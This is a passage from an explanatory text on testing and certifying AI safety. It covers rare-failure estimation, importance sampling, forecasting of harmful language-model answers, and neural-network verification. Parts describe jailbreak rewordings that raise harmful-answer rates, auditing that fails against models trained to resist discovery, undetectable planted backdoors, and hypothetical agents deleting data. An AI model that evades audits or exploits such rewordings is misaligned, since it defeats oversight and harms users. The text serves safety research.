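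The robot may also learn too narrow a rule. If it fails because it drives past parked vans too fast to stop in time, training on ice alone may not fix the problem on wet leaves or a steep slope. If all the added examples of people standing still are at bus stops, the robot could learn to give way at bus stops. Another search from the same starting points might miss both faults. Developers are more likely to remove the cause if they first vary one condition at a time, as Anthropic did with whistleblowing, and then test the repair in situations they kept out of training.

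Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran such a check on AI-designed repairs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and used public benchmarks to decide what to try next.

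The best methods also worked in Petri audits, on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised against, which is good evidence that the repairs extended beyond the training cases. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so people knew what to look for. They may not know this when a search turns up something new.

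A repair can also introduce new failures. To find them, developers can use a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side and searches for situations in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that could lead to a near-collision only with ACAS X and 22 that could lead to one only with TCAS. ACAS X was safer overall, but TCAS sometimes prevented a near-collision by warning the pilots earlier. The robot's developers could compare the retrained policy with the previous one in the same way.

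### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found one if it existed, as with the failed red-team attempts discussed earlier. For the 82 two-aircraft starting positions where the tree search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Random sampling, given the same computing time, found no near-collisions from any of 100 positions, although the tree search found them from some. If the researchers had used only random sampling, they might have concluded that ACAS X was safe from all 100.

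One way to test a search is to plant failures and count how many it finds. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show ten unusual traits, and Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for nine of the traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The result also depended on which model acted out the scenarios. For one planted trait, the instructed and ordinary models' scores differed by only 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played this role, compared with about 6 points when the other models did.

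Planted failures can also be too easy to find. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark on which auditing systems in regular use largely failed when the targets had been trained to resist discovery.

A target may also get a good score because it missed the opportunity to misbehave. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, it placed the temptations later and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some models took fewer unrequested actions, but the transcripts suggested that they had overlooked or ignored the temptation, so their scores don't show what they would have done if they had noticed and pursued it.

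For physical systems, developers can measure how much of the space of possible situations a search has explored. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, *dispersion*, which is the radius of the largest region that contains no tested situation. When there are many factors, dispersion falls very slowly as more situations are tested.

Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant failures that no efficient test can find from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

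## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search can show that the robot fails when someone steps out onto an icy pavement, but not how often that happens in use. The obvious way to measure the rate is to draw trips from the operating distribution and count the failures. If the robot's violation probability is V, then N independent trips produce NV failures on average, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(NV). As a share of the true rate, the typical error is therefore

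1 / √(NV)

An error of 10% requires about a hundred observed failures (NV = 100), which takes 10^8 trips when V = 10^-6. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to a one-in-a-billion event in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and find that it takes 10^11 runs. The zero-failure bound needs fewer trips, since 3 million trips without a failure support an upper limit of one in a million, but the true rate could be a thousand times lower.

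### Testing dangerous situations more often

*Importance sampling* can reach the same precision with far fewer tests. The testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. This is a distribution shift, but a harmless one, because the testers chose it and know its exact size. As before, let Q(s) be how often situation s occurs in use and P(s) how often it occurs in the tests. Statisticians call P the *proposal*. Let fail(s) be 1 if the robot fails in s and 0 if it doesn't. Then

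V = Σ Q(s) · fail(s) = Σ P(s) · [Q(s)/P(s)] · fail(s)

Multiplying and dividing by P(s) leaves the value unchanged and turns the right-hand side into an average over situations drawn from P. The testers can draw N situations from P, give each failure the weight Q(s)/P(s), add up the weights and divide by N. On average this gives exactly V, provided that P can produce every situation in which the robot can fail.

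In an earlier example, icy, crowded nights made up 0.075% of trips. Suppose the developers run 1,000 trips, half of them on such nights, and the robot fails on 10 of those 500 and on none of the others. These nights are about 667 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure counts as 0.0015 of a failure. The ten add up to 0.015, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 1.5 × 10^-5. With plain sampling, the developers would need about 67,000 trips, on average, to see one failure.

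A case with a known answer shows how large the saving can be. Let z be a standard normal variable, which follows the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and count any value above 4.75 as a failure. The true probability is 1.02 × 10^-6. For the proposal, move the same curve so that its centre is at 4.75. Dividing the original density by the new one gives the weight

w(z) = e^(−z²/2) / e^(−(z − 4.75)²/2) = e^(11.28 − 4.75z)

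Half of all draws are now failures. A draw of 4.75 counts as 0.0000126 of a failure and a draw of 5.5 as 0.00000036. The typical error of a single draw is 2.32 times the true probability, so reducing the estimate's error to 10% takes (2.32/0.1)², or about 540 draws.

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that are failures | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.0001% | 98 million |
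| 4.75 | 50% | 540 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 6,400 |
| 9 | 99.999% | 3.7 million |

Moving the curve's centre beyond 4.75 makes failures more common in the tests but the estimate less precise. The original curve falls so steeply that most of its failures lie just above 4.75, where draws from a curve centred at 9 almost never land. Most runs of 1,000 draws from that curve would give an estimate less than a tenth of the true probability.

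Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts, one from too few failures in the tests and one from very unequal weights among those failures. A perfect proposal would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate V, so one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing V, so practical methods try to approximate the proposal.

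### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Testers usually build the proposal around failures that a search has found, so it may not cover failures the search missed. Suppose that values below −4.75 are failures too, which doubles the true probability to 2.03 × 10^-6. Sampling from the proposal centred at 4.75 produces such a value about once in 10^21 draws. The testers will almost certainly never see one, and their estimate will stay close to 1.02 × 10^-6, half the true figure, with a reported error of about 10%.

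The usual diagnostic, the *effective sample size* (Σw)²/Σw², doesn't reveal the problem. It is the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative as the ones observed. In this example, about 270 failures are as informative as about 85 equally weighted ones, whether or not there are more failures below −4.75. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look well behaved even when the sample misses whole groups of failures.

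A *defensive mixture* limits the damage. The testers draw a share α of their situations from the operating distribution itself and the rest from the proposal. The weight becomes

Q(s) / [αQ(s) + (1 − α)P(s)]

which can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, no failure counts more than 10 times. Without the mixture, a draw of −4.75 would count as about 500 trillion failures. This protection is cheap, since it raises the number of draws needed in the example from 540 to at most about 610.

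But the mixture doesn't find the missing failures. Of 610 draws, only about 61 come from the original curve, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.75 is about 1 in 16,000. Those 61 draws are the testers' only evidence about failures that the proposal misses. They would still need about 3 million draws from the original curve to rule out a missed group with a probability above one in a million.

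Some methods combine several proposals. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They sampled from several versions of the model's distribution, each tilted by a different amount towards hard or easy text, and pooled the results. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with known probabilities. It estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events well but found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

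*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. To estimate how often the robot comes too close to a person, the developers run a batch of trips, keep the 10% with the smallest gaps and note the largest gap among them. They copy these trips to refill the batch, vary the copies at random without letting any gap exceed that level, and again keep the closest 10%. If the robot reaches the failure distance after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes this as replacing one extremely rare event with a series of more frequent ones. In the ideal case, reducing the error to 10% takes about 5,400 trips per round, or 32,400 in all. Like a failure search, the method depends on a score, here the gap, that falls as failure approaches. If the score stays flat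 until the failure, the early rounds may discard the trips that would have led to it.

### Dangerous drivers in simulated traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, describes the best-known use of importance sampling for self-driving cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in just ahead of it, at chosen moments, and reweighted the resulting crashes. They removed uneventful moments, which make up almost all of ordinary driving, from the training data so that the vehicles learned from the critical ones. They also tested a real car on closed tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They reported that the method measured crash rates 10^3 to 10^5 times as fast as ordinary testing.

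If that speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road deaths, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough. The result would still depend on the traffic model. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be a third of the true rate, however many tests the developers run.

Driverless fleets have since built up crash records that don't depend on a traffic model. Accelerated testing is still useful for a new software release, which has no crash record yet. A fleet's record can also show whether the simulated rates for earlier releases were right.

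### Rare harmful answers from language models

With a language model, testers can calculate the weights exactly. The model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to measure how often models answer harmful requests. They put 313 requests from StrongREJECT, without any added jailbreak, to five small open models released in 2024 and 2025. First they recorded one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at the ordinary level of randomness.

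| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one answer each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, but they end up ten points apart.

Another language model judged the answers, and 10,000 attempts at each request gave it many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. Even if every Olmo answer it flagged was harmless, its false-alarm rate would be only about one in 50,000. That rate can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B unless the judge makes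 mistakes much more often on Llama's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request means generating more than 3 million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and used the altered version as the proposal, the model from which answers are sampled. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, they could blend the original model's word probabilities into the altered one's, or switch back to the original after the opening words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

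The blending resembles a defensive mixture but protects less against large weights, because it happens at every word. If half of each word's probability comes from the original model, each word's weight is at most 2, but these weights multiply, so the weight of twenty words can reach about a million.

With 500 to 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10 to 20 times as many plain samples (10,000). The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, each tested with 20 leading questions. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and the comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful answers. Nobody has checked the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders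 can't apply it to most commercial models.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could work out separately. In most of their tests, the event was a particular *token* (a word or part of one) appearing in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, even if it never writes the token, and adding up these probabilities over ordinary runs gives a precise reference figure.

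The proposal was a copy of the model trained to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying from the original. The penalty grew whenever the importance weights became too uneven. For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, including the training. After training, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, for events as rare as one in a billion.

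The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. For events more common than about one in 10,000, training the proposal took more computation than it saved.

Yang and colleagues' method doesn't need examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues relied on harmful answers to choose their settings. To estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, for example, Yang and colleagues suggest training the proposal to issue delete commands, since every such failure includes one. They have not yet tested the method on such failures.

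Each of these estimates applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate was 9.3 × 10^-7 for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings soon produce harmful answers, though rates as low as the original wording's are hard to verify. If users chose among the 26 wordings of this request equally often, the worst one alone would make the average rate at least 0.7%.

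### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Users will also send requests that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test set to predict how bad the worst of these requests will be. They start from each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even refused requests are then informative, because one with a probability of 10^-4 is much closer to producing the behaviour than one with 10^-12.

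The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It works as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. For each one, find the share S of requests with a score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the worst of n requests, set S = 1/n and solve for ψ.

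The theory shows that, for many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share follows a straight line. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore adds the same amount to the worst request's ψ, and so multiplies its ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has p = 10^-6 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10^-4, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 will have p = 10^-2.67, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 will have p = 10^-1.78, or 1.7%.

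Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary requests. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the straight-line method underestimated the actual value 34% of the time and the baseline did so 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline.

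In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which a later request had a probability above 50% but no test request did.

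Many requests that are each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer can together make one likely. If 100,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by drawing many elicitation probabilities from the fitted distribution.

Both the straight-line method and the log-normal baseline assume that requests in evaluation and in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Angell and colleagues, who also forecast the worst case for unseen requests, met the assumption by randomly dividing one set of rewordings into a test part and a "deployment" part. The forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. If one request in 10,000 uses a trick that works every time, a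 test set of 900 requests has a 91% chance of not containing the trick, in which case the ten highest scores provide no warning.

### Estimating from a model's internals

Importance sampling has to produce the failure at least once. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that work without producing it. They estimated how often three small language models, given random inputs, would assign the highest probability to a particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between 10^-9 and 10^-5, using about 4.3 billion runs per case, and limited each method to 65,536 runs.

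One of their methods records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the token. A similar calculation for the robot would take the stopping distance from one trip and the pedestrian's distance from another. A thousand trips then give a million pairs, enough to include a bad coincidence that never happened on any one trip. But the result is wrong if the two distances are related, for instance because ice lengthens the stopping distance and also makes people slip into the robot's path.

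Importance sampling gave better estimates than the methods based on internals, and both were better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still argue for studying internals, because inputs that cause a failure can be practically impossible to find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that a secure hash function turns into a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

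In 2026, Parulekar and Liu tested the same models and tokens again and found that importance sampling often estimated the rarest tokens' probabilities as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers wouldn't have in practice. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. Some were far too low because the distribution fitted to the activations was wrong in the tails. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, recombining activations is the better choice.

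The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked on the 2024 study, has since found a way to make estimates without samples for one simple kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a mathematical description of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together. They then use the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same computation would almost always give an estimate of zero.

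These networks had random, untrained weights. The method's guarantees depend on that randomness, and its advantage over sampling shrinks as the network gets deeper. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that handling it will require information about how the training went.

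## Proving good behaviour over a whole set of situations

A calculation that follows inputs through a network's layers can also show that a failure is impossible, which no number of samples can do. The developers state a set of inputs S and a requirement, and then prove that

for every x in S, f(x) meets the requirement

where f is the network. The program that attempts this, a *verifier*, usually works on the opposite statement. It either finds an x in S that breaks the requirement, called a counterexample, or shows that no such x exists.

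### Following a range of inputs through a network

A network with two neurons takes a sensor reading x as input, and the robot brakes if the network's output is above zero.

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
output = a − b

The developers want the robot to brake at every reading from 1 to 1.5. Testing x = 1, 1.2 and 1.5 gives an output of 1 each time, but leaves out 1.37 and infinitely many other readings. *Interval bound propagation* covers them all at once:

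1. The input x is between 1 and 1.5.
2. So a is between 1 and 1.5, and b is between 0 and 0.5.
3. The output is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is largest at 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

The output is therefore at least 0.5, and the robot brakes at every reading in the range.

The true output is exactly 1 throughout. The bounds are looser because step 3 combines a = 1 with b = 0.5, which no single reading produces together. For readings from 1 to 3, the same steps give an output between −1 and 3, so the proof fails even though the requirement still holds. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a refinement of this method as "sound but incomplete". The term also fits plain interval bounds, which never prove a false claim but fail to prove some true ones.

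Depth makes the bounds looser still. Let each extra layer replace a with max(0, 2a − b) and b with the old a. The difference between the two stays at 1, so the true output doesn't change. For readings from 1 to 1.5, the interval bounds grow like this:

| Hidden layers | Bounds on the output | True output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −5 to 7 | 1 |

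With two layers the proof already fails, because the lower bound is no longer above zero.

One remedy is to split the input range into pieces and prove the requirement on each. In the four-layer network, seven equal pieces are narrow enough for the bounds to do this. But with five inputs, splitting each input's range into seven gives 16,807 boxes to check, and an image has thousands of inputs.

Another remedy is to keep the formulas. If the verifier records that a = x and b = x − 1, it can subtract them before putting in the range of x, and gets exactly 1. This works unless a neuron could be either on or off within the range. The verifier must then either enclose the neuron's output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound, or treat on and off as separate cases, which can mean a million cases for twenty such neurons.

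Developers can also train the network to be easy to verify. Interval bounds are quick to compute, so Kohli and colleagues included them in the training objective, which lowered the error rate they could prove on two standard image datasets.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids these calculations because it uses only the network's answers. It turns an existing classifier into a new one, which adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original classifier gives answer A on at least a share pA of noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the new classifier still answers A after any change to the image smaller than

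R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations.

The formula works because changing the image by r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two shares meet when r = R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

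R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

If the values run from 0 to 1, this is a small neighbourhood. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 1.16 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by 0.021, or about five of the 255 brightness steps. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which the certificate doesn't cover.

The certificate is also statistical, because pA can only be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 688 copies all receive answer A, the zero-failure bound gives pA ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all received answer A, R would rise only to about 1.9. Adding more noise raises R for the same shares of answers, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

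The 99.9% refers only to the noise that the testers added around this one image, not to the images the robot will meet. Answer A may still be wrong, and a certificate for one photograph of a pedestrian gives no information about the next photograph.

### What current verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a requirement and a time limit. The 2026 contest had 24 groups of problems, up from 16 in the main track of the 2025 contest, which is reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

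The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between groups:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
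| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to every value | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | Same label after changes of up to 1/255 per value | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Same label after small changes to every value | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

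Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound. The designers of that group had also removed images that a simple method could verify.

Because the problems were selected this way, the share solved is a poor guide to results on ordinary images. In one new group, built from networks trained for provable robustness, only 38 of the 60 problems were settled. Its designer had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems, 5% of which reached the 1,000-second limit, and then oversampled the slow ones.

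In the full run, one network labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the network would still give the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 per value. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the proven share was 35.5%. If the test images are a random sample, the proven shares also estimate how often a new image would have a provably stable, correct label.

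Verifiers can make mistakes. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200. The designers had already removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so a tool that labelled every case as proven would have got the same score. ACT also lost points for ten answers in other groups, so I would put little weight on its perfect result. Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer, in a group that uses well-hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and real processors round.

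### The proven set and the ensemble

A proof can cover every situation if a few numbers describe each situation completely. One group of problems in the competition uses small controllers with two to six inputs, and the task is to prove or disprove that a safety property holds everywhere in a bounded range of states. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems; it proved the property in six and found counterexamples in the other six.

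With camera images, the proven sets are usually tiny. Another group tests whether an indoor robot recognises the same object after its camera moves, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 problems. The movement is typically a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers in five microseconds. Certifying one metre of travel in one direction in one room would take about 50,000 adjoining proofs.

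The main obstacle is that nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and more computing power wouldn't change that. A partial solution is to place an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together. Ladner and colleagues include one such system, a controller for taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that change the look of the scene. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can draw from the stated inputs, but they don't cover wet runways if it never draws them.

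### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof from a network's answers to their effects in the world. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their programme has three components:

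- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the delivery robot, a very simple world model could state that the robot travels at no more than 2 metres per second, starts braking within 0.3 seconds and slows by at least 2.5 metres per second every second. The specification could be that it stops within 1.5 metres of detecting a person. The proof is one line:

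stopping distance ≤ 2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 1.4 metres

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the scale runs from having no model, through learned simulators and expert-audited models, to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. Automated red-teaming is in the middle of the scale for verifiers. A strong guarantee requires at least a proven limit on how much a finite search leaves unchecked.

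### Incomplete world models

Critics object mainly to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the program. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so the other 80% would remain even if the software were perfect. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

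*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the programme's supporters, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, the model can allow a pedestrian to move in any way at up to 2 metres per second, without predicting where they will go. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe whichever movement occurs.

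This removes the need for exact prediction, but it makes the robot more cautious. If the robot takes a second to stop, the person could move up to 2 metres in that time. To rule out contact in every case, the robot must stay more than 2 metres from everyone, so it would hardly move on a busy pavement. The supporters acknowledge a similar drawback in their own example. They suggest certifying that a DNA sequence is harmless by proving that none of its proteins can help a virus enter a human cell, but this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

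The other safeguard is a monitor that compares the real world with the model during operation and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup can recover from any state the main system might reach a step or two later, which is much easier. This approach suits machines that have a safe state to return to. A delivery robot, for example, can usually stop, though it might not be able to on an icy slope.

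Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a model that is occasionally wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A one-hour trip at ten steps a second has 36,000 steps, so an ε of one in a million leaves up to a 3.5% chance that the proof doesn't apply at some point. Reducing this to 0.1% requires an ε of about 3 in 100 million.

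Someone has to measure that error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one trip in a thousand takes 2,995 trips without a model failure, as many as testing the robot directly. The proof saves testing only when developers can reuse the measurement. Limits on people's speed or tyre grip apply to many driving policies, so a retrained robot may need a new proof but not thousands of new trips. If people behave differently around the new policy, the developers have to measure again.

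### Defining harm

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because "never give harmful advice" is harder to state formally than a minimum distance from pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute might track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical. Part of the argument is that even simple forms of checking meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because verifying ordinary neural networks is also NP-complete, and the tools entered in verification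 competitions still settle most of the problems they are given.

Supporters reply that developers can specify safety for one setting at a time, as a list of states the system must not enter. They also argue that other safety methods depend on similar definitions but leave them implicit, whereas outsiders can read and criticise a written specification. They concede that the approach suits chatbots poorly, because natural language is too open a domain, and suggest using it for power grids, supply chains and critical software instead. This concession covers many of the AI systems people now use, which are language models that take open-ended requests.

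The programme's main public funder, the British government research agency ARIA, has since moved towards these narrower uses. Dalrymple initially led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025, the agency cancelled plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the abilities the team would have developed (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often state exactly what a program or circuit must do.

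### When proofs become cheap

That expectation about AI progress has held up well for mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that people had expected this to take years. The work took 11 days and involved 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform.

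Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically. The part that does the checking can be small enough for experts to inspect. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders.

The clearest gain for certification is in conventional software. A company could prove that the robot's emergency-stop program always sends the brake command within its time limit, and prove it again after every update. Until recently, such proofs took so much expert labour that they were worthwhile for only a few critical programs.

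AI can make neural-network verifiers less work to write. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Verifiers could also output proofs that an independent program checks, so that a bug in the verifier could no longer produce a false certificate. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

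Proof methods that take less computation cannot help when the network lacks the property to be proved. All the traffic-sign problems that α,β-CROWN settled had counterexamples. A better prover would only have found them sooner, so the developers would need a better network.

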